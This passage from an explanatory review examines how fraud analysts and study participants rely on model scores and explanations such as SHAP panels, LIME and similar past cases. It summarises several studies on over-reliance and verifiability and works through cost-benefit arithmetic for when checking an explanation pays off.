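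If the model is right in 24 of the 40 unfamiliar cases, an analyst who always follows it makes 42 + 24 = 66 correct decisions. An analyst who follows it in the familiar cases and goes against it in the unfamiliar ones makes 42 + 16 = 58.

| Model right in unfamiliar cases | Always follow the model | Go against it when unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 40 | 66 | 58 |
| 20 of 40 | 62 | 62 |
| 12 of 40 | 54 | 70 |

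In the top row, familiarity helps predict whether the model is right: it is right 70% of the time when the explanation looks familiar to the analyst and 60% when it doesn't. But rejecting the model's answer whenever the explanation looks unfamiliar still results in eight fewer correct decisions, because the model is right in most of those cases. Rejecting those answers would improve accuracy only if more than half of them were wrong.

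The analysts said they set the panel aside and looked at the order themselves, which is milder than going against the model. If an analyst's own judgement is right in 28 of the 40 unfamiliar cases, this policy gives 42 + 28 = 70 correct decisions however good the model is. It beats following the model as long as the analyst is right more often than the model in those cases. An unfamiliar explanation is therefore a good reason to look more closely at the order, but a much weaker reason to do the opposite of what the model suggests.

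The unequal costs of errors complicate this further. The merchant estimates that a missed fraud on a $100 order costs $300 and a wrongful decline costs $80. The table shows the losses on the 40 unfamiliar cases if the model leans toward the same decision in all of them.

| Model's lean | Model right in | Loss if the analyst follows it | Loss if the analyst goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decline | 24 of 40 | $1,280 | $7,200 |
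| Decline | 12 of 40 | $2,240 | $3,600 |
| Approve | 24 of 40 | $4,800 | $1,920 |
| Approve | 12 of 40 | $8,400 | $960 |

When the model leans towards declining an order for an unfamiliar reason, following it is cheaper if it is right in at least nine of the 40 cases, so 12 is enough. When it leans towards approving, it has to be right in at least 32. An analyst at this merchant should therefore be far more sceptical of a strange reason to approve an order than of a strange reason to decline it, rather than follow a simple rule like "ignore what doesn't make sense", which treats both the same way.

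Finding out which row applies takes a lot of data. If the model were right in 24 of 40 unfamiliar cases, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 percentage points either way, so its true accuracy could still be below half. Telling 60% accuracy from 50% with any confidence takes roughly 100 such cases with known outcomes, and an analyst who gives up on explanations after one bad morning has seen far fewer.

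### How people overrule a model, or fail to

The example assumes that people apply the test consistently. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023) examines what people actually do, using a study in which 26 participants thought aloud as they made decisions with a model's help. Half used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other half guessed someone's profession from an online biography. Most participants worked with machine learning, and neither task required professional expertise.

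Each participant made 16 decisions alone and then made them again with the model's prediction and an explanation. For eight of the decisions, the explanation was a feature attribution produced with LIME. For the other eight, it was two similar cases from the model's training data, each shown with the model's prediction and the true answer. The researchers chose the cases so that the model was wrong in 6 of the 16 decisions.

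Adding up the published counts for both tasks gives these numbers of correct decisions:

| | Feature attribution: alone | Feature attribution: with model | Similar cases: alone | Similar cases: with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model right (130 decisions) | 95 | 114 | 88 | 114 |
| Model wrong (78 decisions) | 31 | 16 | 38 | 34 |
| Total (208 decisions) | 126 | 130 | 126 | 148 |

With feature attributions, people made 19 more correct decisions when the model was right but 15 fewer when it was wrong. They did equally well with similar cases when the model was right, and kept most of their correct answers when it was wrong.

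The recordings help explain the losses. In 31 decisions, people who had been right on their own then saw a wrong prediction with a feature attribution, and in 18 of these they switched to the wrong answer. In eight of the 18, they admitted they had little idea of the answer, so they had nothing to compare the explanation with and deferred to the model. In six they agreed with the explanation, and in four they disagreed with it but still followed the prediction. Fit with experience therefore often didn't help people reject a wrong prediction.

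The opposite error, abandoning a correct answer, was rarer. In 95 decisions, both the person and the model had been right, and people with feature attributions abandoned the correct answer in only six, mostly because they objected to a detail such as the exact weight of one feature. Disagreement over weights also led to the only three cases in which someone with a feature attribution corrected both the model and their own first answer.

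Fraud analysts may make a different mix of errors. They know their field and have stronger views about what a suspicious order looks like, so they may defer to the model less and reject its advice more often. Chen and colleagues cite research on child-welfare caseworkers that supports this possibility. Less experienced staff followed risk scores more closely, while senior staff did more screening of their own.

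Disagreeing with a weight is an especially weak reason to reject a fraud score. An analyst may know that a large order is a warning sign, but they can't learn from their work whether it should add 40 points or 95. The panel also doesn't show how inputs interact, which can make a sensible model look too simple. One participant in the income task doubted that the model had adjusted a feature's contribution based on the person's occupation, although a random forest can do this.

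The recordings also show that people can interpret a prediction in a way that makes the explanation fit. One participant saw the prediction "professor" for a biography whose highlighted words were medical. After realizing that the person could be a professor of medicine, the participant accepted both the explanation and the prediction. Others who saw "engineer" pictured a particular type of engineer and judged the weight by whether it suited that type.

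Fraud analysts can also interpret the same explanation in more than one way. A distance of 900 km between the internet connection and the billing address fits both a customer on holiday and a thief with a stolen card number. The explanation will seem to make sense whichever possibility the analyst thinks of first. The explanation panel can also influence which one comes to mind. Some participants said that highlighted words made them think less or led them to scan the colours instead of reading the text. An analyst who reads the panel before the order may then judge the explanation against an impression it helped create.

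Similar cases gave people firmer evidence, because they could check how the model had done on comparable people and consider whether the differences mattered. When the model had been wrong on both examples, most participants took that as a warning, and in this study its prediction for the current case was always wrong too. Participants sometimes learned from the examples. One noticed that a biography and an example mentioned the same organization, worked out that it had to do with teaching, and switched their answer from "psychologist" to "teacher".

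This is a small exploratory study, and its design limits what can be learned from it about explanations. It had no condition that showed the prediction alone, so the 15 lost decisions may be due more to the wrong predictions than to the feature attributions shown with them. The comparison between the two displays is less affected by this problem, although Chen and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin, showing similar cases helped less than showing feature attributions.

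The high share of model errors also matters. The two models were right 62.5% of the time in the study, but about 78% of the time on average on ordinary test data. If people had behaved the same way at the higher rate, they would have been right about 65% of the time alone, 73% with feature attributions and 78% with similar cases, so the best display would only have matched the model by itself.

### Familiar form and familiar content

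People in finance also judge whether an explanation looks like the ones they are used to. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) interviewed 20 people who work with AI systems in finance, mostly managers, developers and strategists at banks and software vendors. Few of them review individual cases. The researchers asked them to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and explain their ranking. Most treated accuracy and compliance as preconditions and said ease of understanding determines whether people adopt a system.

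One interviewee built a credit model for a bank and showed the business team SHAP plots. The team was used to regression coefficients, which give each input one fixed weight, and could not follow the plots. He eventually sorted the inputs by hand into those that raised the result, those that lowered it and those with a more complicated effect. The content was much the same, but the team could now compare it with what they knew.

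Some of that content was unfamiliar too. The model used signals such as app logins and cash machine visits. It also rated clients less favourably if they had a personal loan but no credit card, which Evite and colleagues describe as counter-intuitive. According to the interviewee, the bank expanded its credit card base by 40% with this approach while keeping risk within its limits. A team that rejected every input it found strange might have missed this growth. But a model can do well overall with a few bad inputs, so the result doesn't show that each strange input was sound.

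The account also comes from the person who built the model. Evite and colleagues warn that they could not verify such accounts and that interviews may miss less visible failures, such as abandoned projects. They also cite an experiment in which SHAP explanations increased finance managers' trust, so unfamiliar plots do not deter everyone.

Analysts with less time have to rely more on a first impression. An interviewee at an electronic money company said its financial crime investigators have to clear a case in one to three days. They can look into a reason that seems odd, whereas the merchant's analysts spend less than a minute of their own time on an average order.

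### When there is no explanation to judge

Some reviewers see a score or a label without any reasons for it. Gerlings and Constantiou (2022), in *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, studied a European bank that was testing a model on money-laundering alerts. They held 23 interviews with staff, including investigators, developers and the planners who distribute alerts. The bank checks transactions against 70 to 100 fixed rules, and a random forest then scores some of the resulting alerts from 1 to 100. In one version, the bank used the scores to close the least suspicious alerts automatically, which cut investigators' workload by about 20%. In another, investigators handled the alerts themselves and could see whether the model rated the risk as low, medium or high.

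Investigators can tell why a fixed rule flagged a transaction because they know what triggers it. The model's rating is not self-explanatory in this way, but it still influenced people. One investigator never looked at the numbers but said the priority label "influences me quite a bit". Another thought it might help some colleagues and bias others. A planner asked what a low score meant and worried that investigators would lose time trying to understand high ones. Gerlings and Constantiou see a risk that investigators will put little effort into alerts with low scores, though they did not measure this.

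They also found no lack of trust in the model, and suggest this may be because it removed false alerts and didn't otherwise change people's work. That is a reason to like a system, but it is little evidence that the ratings are right. The investigators had few opportunities to notice a bad rating because the screen showed no reasons for it.

Staff wanted context in terms they knew from their work. One investigator said that a manual review gives a broader picture, including where customers live, how they usually behave and which shops they use. A data scientist at the bank thought the available explanation would satisfy an auditor but be of no use to investigators. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that the bank consider replacing the score with something more informative, such as LIME. They did not test this, and LIME brought no measurable improvement in the merchant experiment.

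Banks sometimes deliberately withhold a model's reasons from the employees who use it. Kuiper, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector*, describe a Dutch bank where a model marks mortgages with traffic-light colours to help employees assess them. The bank tells these employees little about how the model works or why it chose a colour, so that nobody can game the system. The researchers heard this from the bank's specialists and managers, not from the employees who use the colours. If the model marks a mortgage red but an employee judges from experience that it is sound, the employee can't tell whether the model has found a real problem or made a mistake.

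## Checking an explanation against other data, and when the check is worth the time

One of the merchant's three analysts double-checked the explanations. Checking a single line of the panel can mean asking four questions: whether the stated value is true, whether it is unusual for this customer, whether the model used it, and whether it points to fraud. Each question needs different data, and the analyst's screen shows only some of it.

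### Four questions about one line

One line in the camera panel shows the $640 amount as four times this card's usual order. The account's history might list 11 earlier orders, eight paid with this card and three with an older one.

| Question | What would answer it | Camera order |
|---|---|---|
| Is the value true? | The card's order history | Yes. The eight orders average $160 |
| Is it unusual for this customer? | The account's order history | No. The customer bought a $590 lens with the older card |
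| Did the model use it? | Running the model again with another amount | Not on the screen |
| Does it point to fraud? | The outcomes of comparable past orders | Not on the screen |

Although the line is correct about the card, it gives a misleading picture of the customer. An analyst can see that in a few seconds, but the model's score may not account for it if the model's input covers only the current card.

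Checking the panel's value against the order history is a weaker check than it seems, because both probably draw on the same database. A match mostly shows that the software copied the value correctly. If a customer types an old address in a new format, both may list it as new. An analyst would need another source, such as a map or a call to the customer, to catch the error.

Finding out whether the model used the amount requires changing the amount and checking the score. A data scientist might enter $160 and see the score fall from 560 to 480. This 80-point drop need not equal the 95 points in the panel, because a Shapley value averages over many combinations of inputs.

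To tell whether the amount points to fraud, the analyst has to look at other orders. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 orders in the review band are fraudulent, and that 60 of the frauds and 170 of the honest orders are at least four times the card's usual amount. Of these 230 orders, 26% are fraudulent, which is above the 21% at which declining becomes cheaper for this merchant. But suppose 50 of the 230 come from accounts with an earlier undisputed order of similar size, and only five of those 50 are frauds. The fraud rate for customers like this one is then 10%, so the analyst should approve the order.

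The score already takes the amount into account, so an analyst who sees 560 and becomes even more suspicious after reading the red line has counted the same evidence twice. The lens is more useful evidence because the model may not have had data on it.

### Explanations that people can verify

An analyst can confirm all six lines of the panel and still not know whether to approve the order. Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that this is the usual situation, because an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the model's answer, and most explanations instead describe how the model reached it.

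Their main example is a maze. An AI system answers that the maze has a way out and highlights the path. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can follow the highlighted one and see whether it crosses a wall. A feature attribution doesn't let an analyst check the model's answer this way. It may reveal an obvious mistake, but a model can also be wrong for a plausible reason or right for a bad one. An analyst who spots a bad reason still has to review the order from the beginning.

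Fok and Weld sorted 29 published results by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's recommendation. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, including the half-fraud experiment with the merchant's analysts, they did not. In the remaining three, people working with the AI outperformed both, but they also did so when shown only the AI's recommendation and confidence score.

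This pattern is less convincing because Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves when the results were already public. All five successes also came from tasks with definite answers, such as trivia questions and mazes, while many of the failures came from predictions about people, so the tasks may explain some of the difference.

Fok and Weld also concede that verification comes in degrees and can work in one direction only. If an explanation shows a path that runs through a wall, the path is wrong, but the maze may still have an exit. Checks in fraud review are often like this. If the analyst finds the "new" address in an old order, one reason for suspicion disappears, but the order could still be fraudulent. Chance also limits what can be verified. Fok and Weld describe two identical loan applications, one from a borrower who repays and one from a borrower who defaults. No explanation of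 the application could show which borrower would default.

Full verification seems too strict a standard for fraud review. The merchant's analysts only need a good idea of whether the probability of fraud is above 21%. Finding the lens lowered that probability from 26% to 10%, which changes the decision without proving anything. Fok and Weld accept that explanations can also be useful for other purposes, such as finding faults in a model or satisfying an auditor.

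Some lines in an explanation come close to proof. For example, if the panel lists three orders that the same device placed last week and that cardholders have since disputed, the analyst can open those orders and confirm this.

Experiments support a milder version of the argument, that people check an explanation when checking takes little effort compared with doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, asked 731 online participants to pick the true exit of a maze from four options. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Whenever it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

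On small and medium mazes, participants accepted wrong suggestions about as often with a highlighted path as without one. On the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the path reduced over-reliance. Written directions for the same path ("left, up, right") were harder to follow and were no better than the suggestion alone. When the software coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version. Participants also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

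Fraud panels are very different from the blue path in the mazes, where every error was visible in the explanation. All six lines of a fraud panel can be true of an honest customer, so a mistaken flag may not be visible in the panel. Reading the panel also saves little work, because the analyst still has to look at the order.

### A test of SHAP on alerts

*A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested whether SHAP panels help people tell true alerts from false ones. Van Ipenburg works at Rabobank, a Dutch bank, but the 159 participants were nearly all students and the alerts were unrelated to fraud.

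In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged ten people whom a random forest had classified as earning more than $50,000 a year. For each person, they saw five census details and the model's confidence score, gave an answer, and then saw the same person again with a SHAP panel. They were right 59% of the time without the panel and 61% with it. A further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points, which is stronger evidence against a large benefit than failing to find an effect. On a separate set of cases, participants rated their mental effort at 4.74 out of 9 without the panel and 4.81 with it.

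The second experiment gave 57 people 13 details about each of several Portuguese school pupils and a prediction of the pupil's mathematics grade. Each participant saw some pupils with a panel and others without. Again, the researchers found no significant difference in accuracy or effort, but this result is much less precise. The confidence interval for the main effect runs from halving the odds of a correct answer to more than doubling them. The researchers had also measured people's expectations beforehand with 20 students, and they found no sign that panels helped more when they matched those expectations. The timing data did not suit their statistical test, so they drew no conclusion about speed.

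The panels changed how people reasoned. Participants explained each answer in writing, and for five pupils the panel seemed to affect which details they mentioned.

| Detail | SHAP value | Mentioned without panel | Mentioned with panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absences | 0.08 | 2 of 20 | 11 of 29 |
| Previous failures | 0.05 | 5 of 20 | 11 of 25 |
| Higher education | −0.08 | 1 of 17 | 8 of 27 |
| Absences (another pupil) | 0.04 | 3 of 30 | 8 of 22 |
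| Paid mathematics classes | −0.01 | 1 of 28 | 4 of 16 |

The numbers are small, and the researchers looked closely only at the largest differences, so some of those differences may be due to chance. Still, they found no detail that people considered without the panel but ignored with it. Even the paid classes, which barely affected the score, came up more often with the panel. If a panel adds things to think about and removes none, it will tend to make reviews longer, as TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter did at the merchant.

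After the first experiment, participants discussed the cases in groups and wrote 22 reports on how they could have told true alerts from false ones. They cited the person's details most often, followed by the confidence score. When the SHAP panel made sense to them, they took it as support for the prediction. When it didn't, they usually adjusted the score in their heads, and a panel rarely changed their minds. Weerts and colleagues find this reliance on the score worrying, because a raw confidence score of 70% often doesn't mean the model is right 70% of the time.

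The participants could check the SHAP panel only against the few details in front of them. They could judge whether a line in the panel made sense, but they couldn't look up an order history or call anyone. The study is therefore good evidence that a SHAP panel adds little by itself, but weaker evidence about analysts who can follow up on what the panel lists.

### Similar past cases as evidence

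A display of similar past cases comes closer to showing whether something points to fraud, because it includes outcomes. Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy built one and showed it to fraud analysts at Rabobank (*Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts*, 2019). Their display draws the past transactions most similar to the alert as dots around it. Closer dots are more similar, and each dot's colour shows the true outcome. If most of the nearest dots are false alarms, the new alert may well be one too.

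The software needs a definition of "similar". The researchers used the weighted distance between transactions *a* and *b*:

$$d_{ab} = \sqrt{\sum_j w_j\,(z_{aj} - z_{bj})^2}$$

Here *z* can stand for the transaction's details or for their Shapley values, and the weights *w* can make some inputs count more than others. The choice of *z* affects which transactions count as close. For example, payments of $9,990 and $10,010 are almost identical, but a model with a rule at $10,000 may treat them quite differently, and a distance based on Shapley values would then separate them.

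To estimate how useful the display could be, the researchers simulated a user who looks at the *k* nearest cases and gives closer ones more weight:

$$c = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} y_j / d_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} 1 / d_j}$$

In this formula, *y* is 1 for a fraud and 0 otherwise. Suppose an alert's five neighbours are honest transactions at distances 1 and 4 and frauds at distances 2, 2 and 4. The frauds have a combined weight of 1.25 out of 2.5, so the simulated user puts the chance of fraud at 50%. A plain count would give 60%.

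On fraud data from a major Dutch bank, the simulated user mostly ranked alerts better than the model's own confidence score did. Distances based on Shapley values worked best. On the census income dataset, the simulated user did worse than the model on average. On two of the four datasets, including the fraud data, the simulated user typically needed about 20 neighbours to beat the model, so showing an analyst only the most similar case may not be enough.

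However, the simulated user is a formula. If it ranks alerts better than the model does, the bank could build it into the software without involving an analyst. Real people would also weigh the dots less exactly than the formula does, and 20 cases is a small sample. If six of the 20 are frauds, the estimated fraud rate is 30%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. That range would be too wide to settle whether to approve or decline the transaction at the merchant.

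Four Rabobank analysts tried the display in individual sessions, thinking aloud as they worked. It appeared on a dashboard with the model's confidence score and a SHAP panel. The analysts rated it 5.64 out of 7 for usefulness and 5.96 on a second scale, apparently for ease of use. From their comments, the researchers concluded that the display made visible the analysts' intuitions about which fraud rules to trust, and expected it to help most with alerts for which analysts had no strong intuition yet. The researchers did not measure whether the analysts made better decisions or how long they took, so the evidence for showing similar cases in fraud review consists of a simulation and four favourable opinions. In a small study by Chen and colleagues, people resisted wrong predictions better with similar cases than with feature attributions, which is encouraging, but the study did not involve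 fraud.

The outcomes can also be wrong or missing. The researchers point out that banks often never learn the truth about a money laundering case, and suggest a separate colour for unverified ones. A merchant has a similar problem with declined orders, since no cardholder will dispute a payment that never went through. Old cases also become less useful as thieves change their methods.

### How briefly people look

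Many people don't read explanations closely enough to check anything. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) analysed the decisions of 283 non-expert online participants who predicted whether university students would drop out. Participants made an initial prediction, saw the AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final prediction. In 44.8% of cases, they spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

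The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to pick the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction. This figure overstates how careless they were, because the instruction appeared in the easiest task, where everyone's first choice was correct and the AI agreed with it. Participants generally spent about half as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't.

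This is a sensible way to save time, but fraudulent orders that both the analyst and the model miss go almost unchecked, because their agreement gives the analyst no reason to look again. Missed fraud is also the more expensive kind of error at this merchant.

An analyst also can't assume that an alert is genuine because a few strong reasons dominate the explanation panel, so a quick look at the panel doesn't replace a check against other data. *Explainable fraud detection under fixed false positive rate*, a manuscript that has not been peer reviewed, compares SHAP attributions for true and false alerts on a public set of 284,807 card transactions. The top three inputs accounted for about 54% of the total attribution in real frauds and 55% in false alerts. The comparison covers only how concentrated the attributions were, so particular inputs could still differ between true and false alerts.

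### When a check pays for itself

Checks take time from other reviews. In the merchant experiment, reviews averaged 51.3 seconds with the score alone and 67.3 seconds with TreeSHAP. At those rates, an analyst could complete 561 reviews in eight hours with the score alone, but 428 with TreeSHAP. These counts assume no breaks, and both averages include the time allowed for senior reviews, but a loss of almost a quarter is still substantial.

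A check is worth making if

$$p \times L > t \times c$$

where *p* is the chance that the check corrects an error, *L* is the loss this avoids, *t* is the time it takes in seconds, and *c* is the cost of a second.

Suppose an analyst who costs $30 an hour is about to approve a $100 order, and a missed fraud would cost $300. A two-minute check costs $1, so it is worth making if it has more than a 0.33% chance of catching a fraud. By this calculation, analysts should check almost everything.

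But wages understate the cost of an analyst's time when the queue is full, because every extra minute spent on one order leaves others unreviewed. Suppose the software approves those orders automatically, all orders are worth $100 and 15% are fraudulent. Approving everything loses 0.15 × $300 = $45 per order. With the score alone, the merchant's analysts missed 50.7% of frauds and declined 12% of honest orders, which costs 0.15 × 0.507 × $300 + 0.85 × 0.12 × $80, or about $31 per order. Each review therefore saves about $14, or 27 cents per second of review time, over 30 times the wage.

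The table shows how likely a check must be to correct an error before it pays.

| Check | Error it could correct | Quiet day | Full queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 seconds, $100 order | Missed fraud | 0.04% | 1.5% |
| 16 seconds, $100 order | Wrongful decline | 0.17% | 5.5% |
| 2 minutes, $100 order | Missed fraud | 0.33% | 10.9% |
| 2 minutes, $100 order | Wrongful decline | 1.25% | 41% |
| 2 minutes, $640 order | Missed fraud | 0.05% | 1.7% |
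| 2 minutes, $640 order | Wrongful decline | 0.2% | 6.4% |

When the merchant's analysts saw only the score, about 9% of the orders they approved were fraudulent. So when the queue is full, spending two minutes checking every $100 approval would lose money even if the checks caught every fraud. The same check on the $640 camera pays for itself if it has at least a 1.7% chance of catching a fraud.

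Checks can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one, and the rule has to subtract the cost of those errors. Suppose analysts spend 16 seconds checking each of 1,000 orders of $100 that they were about to approve. They catch 20 frauds, which saves $6,000, but also decline 25 honest orders, which costs $2,000. The net gain is $4 per order. On a quiet day, that more than covers the 13 cents of wages. When the queue is full, the check loses money because 16 seconds of an analyst's time cost about $4.37.

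The same calculation applies to the whole panel. If TreeSHAP adds 16 seconds to every review on a full queue, it has to cut PDR by about 1.3 points to make up for the lost time. The experiment was too small to show whether it achieves that.

These figures depend on what happens to orders that nobody reviews. If those orders wait until the next morning instead of going through automatically, a lost minute tries customers' patience but doesn't lose the merchant a $14 review. The hardest number to estimate is *p*. A merchant could have analysts record a decision before and after a check on a sample of orders, then wait to see which orders cardholders dispute.

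### Managers' targets and busy seasons

Managers set this balance through the targets they give analysts, and they can use the rule to decide how to change those targets in a busy season. Suppose a two-minute check has a 2% chance of catching a missed fraud. The check is then worth the time for any order above about $17 on a quiet day, but only for orders above about $550 when the queue is full. A manager who wants faster reviews on Black Friday could therefore raise the order value at which analysts start checking, instead of asking them to hurry through every order.

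A simple reviews-per-hour target gives analysts the wrong incentive. Checking an explanation lowers the analyst's speed figure, while the merchant gets the benefit, and a $20 order counts as much towards the target as a $2,000 one. The maze participants checked more when correct answers paid more, which suggests that people respond to such incentives, at least when the incentives affect them directly.

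Feedback can instead push analysts to check too much. They hear about the frauds they missed, but nobody can show them the frauds they caught with the time saved by skipping a check. Fok and Weld argue for judging people's reliance on AI by what they could expect at the time, not by how a single case turned out. By that standard, an analyst who skips a check with a tiny chance of finding anything has decided well, even if the order turns out to be fraudulent.

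Busy seasons may also make the panel less informative. If many customers buy presents in December, large amounts and new shipping addresses become more common among legitimate orders, so a red line for either is weaker evidence of fraud than in March. Checking what is usual for the customer at that time of year then matters more, although analysts have less time for it.

Time pressure also changes how people use advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) gave online participants logic puzzles about choosing the right medicine for a sick alien. Some saw the AI's recommendation and explanation at the start, some saw them only after making a first choice, some got a mixture and some had no help. In the larger experiment, with 316 people, half the conditions added time pressure with on-screen timers. Under pressure,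 people who saw the advice at the start were faster than those in the other groups and accepted more of its errors. Without pressure, the researchers did not see this difference.

They suggest that people anchor on advice, adjust from it as they think, and stop adjusting sooner when they are in a hurry. The merchant's analysts see the score from the start, so it could affect them in the same way, although a score of 560 is a weaker anchor than a recommended medicine. The analysts are also experienced professionals, and their cases can't be settled with certainty by following a set of rules.

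Showing the advice after a first decision may help, since earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance. But it can also lead experts to pay less attention to good advice. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study in which time pressure sometimes raised and sometimes lowered reliance on advice shown this way, depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

Their smaller experiment, with 159 people, switched the timer on and off in five-minute blocks. Once participants had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed much the same after the timer was turned off. A 20-minute session is weak evidence about a whole season, but if a merchant relaxes its targets in January, its analysts may not go back to checking as they did before.

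## Why confidence can rise when decisions do not improve

Analysts have little reason to check a decision they already feel sure of, so a panel that raises confidence without improving decisions could do harm. The merchant's three analysts felt more confident with some explanations but caught no more fraud. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, by Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, found a similar pattern in 3,735 case reviews by 37 people. It compared eight ways of calculating Shapley values with a control that had no explanation. None of the eight reliably made reviewers more accurate, but three clearly made them more confident.

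The researchers see this as a sign of automation bias. Their results are compatible with that but don't establish it, and only five of the 37 participants were professional fraud analysts.

### What stands in for a missing input

To calculate a Shapley value, software replaces some of the order's inputs with other values and scores the result. The eight variants differ in which replacement values they use.

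Suppose a model gives every order 300 points and adds 200 if the shipping address is new. Whether the device is new does not affect the score. Among past orders, 20% have a new address and 20% a new device, and 80% of the orders from a new device also have a new address. The order under review has both, so it scores 500.

| Variant | What replaces a missing input | New address | New device |
|---|---|---|---|
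| Zero baseline | Zero, which here means "not new" | +200 | 0 |
| Mean baseline | The input's average, here 0.2 | +160 | 0 |
| Uniform | Any possible value, all equally likely | +100 | 0 |
| Marginal | Values taken together from a random past order | +160 | 0 |
| Joint-marginal | Random past values, drawn separately for each input | +160 | 0 |
| Conditional | Values from past orders that match this one on the known inputs | +100 | +60 |
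| Search counterfactual | Values from an altered order that gets a different result, here one with a familiar address | +200 | 0 |
| Filtered conditional | Values from past orders in a chosen score range, here the high scores | 0 | 0 |

Every row is a correct Shapley calculation for the same model and the same order. The last row gives no reasons because every high-scoring order has a new address, so this order does not stand out among them.

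The conditional variant assigns points to the device, even though the model never uses it. The average score is 340 across all transactions, but 300 + 0.8 × 200 = 460 across those with a new device, because a new device usually comes with a new address. The device therefore adds 120 points when it is considered before the address and none when it is considered after, which averages to 60.

This also happens with real data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a model of mortality risk that did not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still ranked body mass index as important, because it is correlated with inputs the model did use, such as arm circumference. The paper also shows that attributions measured against a baseline of zero can depend on an arbitrary choice of coding. In its example, being male contributes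 0 to a prediction if men are coded as 0 and −10 if men are coded as 1, although the two models are equivalent.

The marginal variant gives no credit to unused inputs, but it can create impossible orders, such as one from an account that was opened today but has 11 earlier purchases. The model's score for such an order may mean little. Chen, Covert and colleagues recommend marginal values to find out what a model computes and conditional values to find out what information its predictions depend on.

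Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that different ways of applying Shapley values to a model give very different results. The theorem that supporters often cite, that Shapley values are the only attributions to satisfy certain rules of fair division, does not in their view settle how to apply those rules to a model. Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that "the Shapley value" of an input is underdetermined until someone states how the calculation treats missing inputs. For tabular data, such as payment records, they recommend the marginal version of TreeSHAP as the default. The name TreeSHAP alone is ambiguous because another version approximates the conditional variant.

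Speed also limits the choice. Psychoula and colleagues needed 23 seconds to explain one random forest prediction with 600 reference transactions and 222 seconds with 4,000. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues avoided this delay by training neural networks to estimate each variant's Shapley values almost instantly.

### What the reviewers did

The cases came from five datasets. One contained card payments from a real fraud system, and the others covered consumer credit, home equity loans, health in pregnancy and income. For each case, participants saw the model's score and the case details. Except in the control, they also saw a bar chart of the four largest Shapley values with reason codes. They chose "risk" or "no risk", rated their confidence as weak, moderate or strong, and rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

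The researchers randomized which variant people saw and kept the layout the same, so practice is less likely to have distorted the comparison than in the merchant experiment. Their statistical model also adjusted for dataset, case difficulty and reviewer experience.

The results are odds ratios, the number by which the odds of an outcome are multiplied. If a reviewer would be right in 80% of cases, the odds are 4 to 1, and an odds ratio of 1.5 raises them to 6 to 1, or 86%. The table gives 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Accuracy and confidence are compared with no explanation, and clarity is compared with the average explanation.

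| Variant | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Rated clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 1.04 (0.71–1.52) | 1.20 (0.94–1.53) | 0.57 (0.46–0.70) |
| Mean baseline | 1.05 (0.71–1.55) | 1.49 (1.16–1.91) | 1.17 (0.93–1.48) |
| Uniform | 0.84 (0.58–1.22) | 1.02 (0.79–1.31) | 0.79 (0.63–0.99) |
| Marginal | 0.76 (0.53–1.09) | 1.11 (0.87–1.42) | 1.18 (0.94–1.49) |
| Joint-marginal | 1.19 (0.81–1.74) | 1.20 (0.92–1.56) | 1.52 (1.19–1.94) |
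| Conditional | 0.99 (0.68–1.44) | 1.58 (1.23–2.02) | 1.23 (0.98–1.54) |
| Search counterfactual | 1.02 (0.69–1.50) | 1.55 (1.20–2.00) | 1.25 (0.97–1.61) |
| Filtered conditional | 0.79 (0.54–1.15) | 1.30 (1.02–1.65) | 0.68 (0.54–0.86) |

The increases in confidence with the conditional, search counterfactual and mean baseline variants are unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for eight comparisons. If reviewers without an explanation had rated half their decisions "strong", an odds ratio of 1.58 would raise that to 61%. The filtered conditional variant only just reached significance and would not be significant after allowing for the eight comparisons. All eight estimates are above 1, but they are not independent, because each comparison uses the same control reviews. If confidence happened to be low in those reviews, all eight ratios would be too high.

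The accuracy results are much less certain than "no improvement" suggests. For a reviewer who would be right 80% of the time without help, the joint-marginal interval runs from 77% to 87%, and the marginal interval from 68% to 81%. The study therefore can't rule out a useful gain in the joint-marginal case or serious harm in the marginal case. The eight accuracy estimates average about 0.95, so there is no sign of a general improvement that each comparison was too small to detect.

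Reviewers rated the joint-marginal variant clearest, but its effect on confidence was modest and could be zero. The conditional variant raised confidence most, although its interval overlaps with that of the joint-marginal variant, so the ranking is uncertain. The filtered conditional variant gives more direct evidence that clarity and confidence can differ, because reviewers found it confusing but still tended to be more confident with it.

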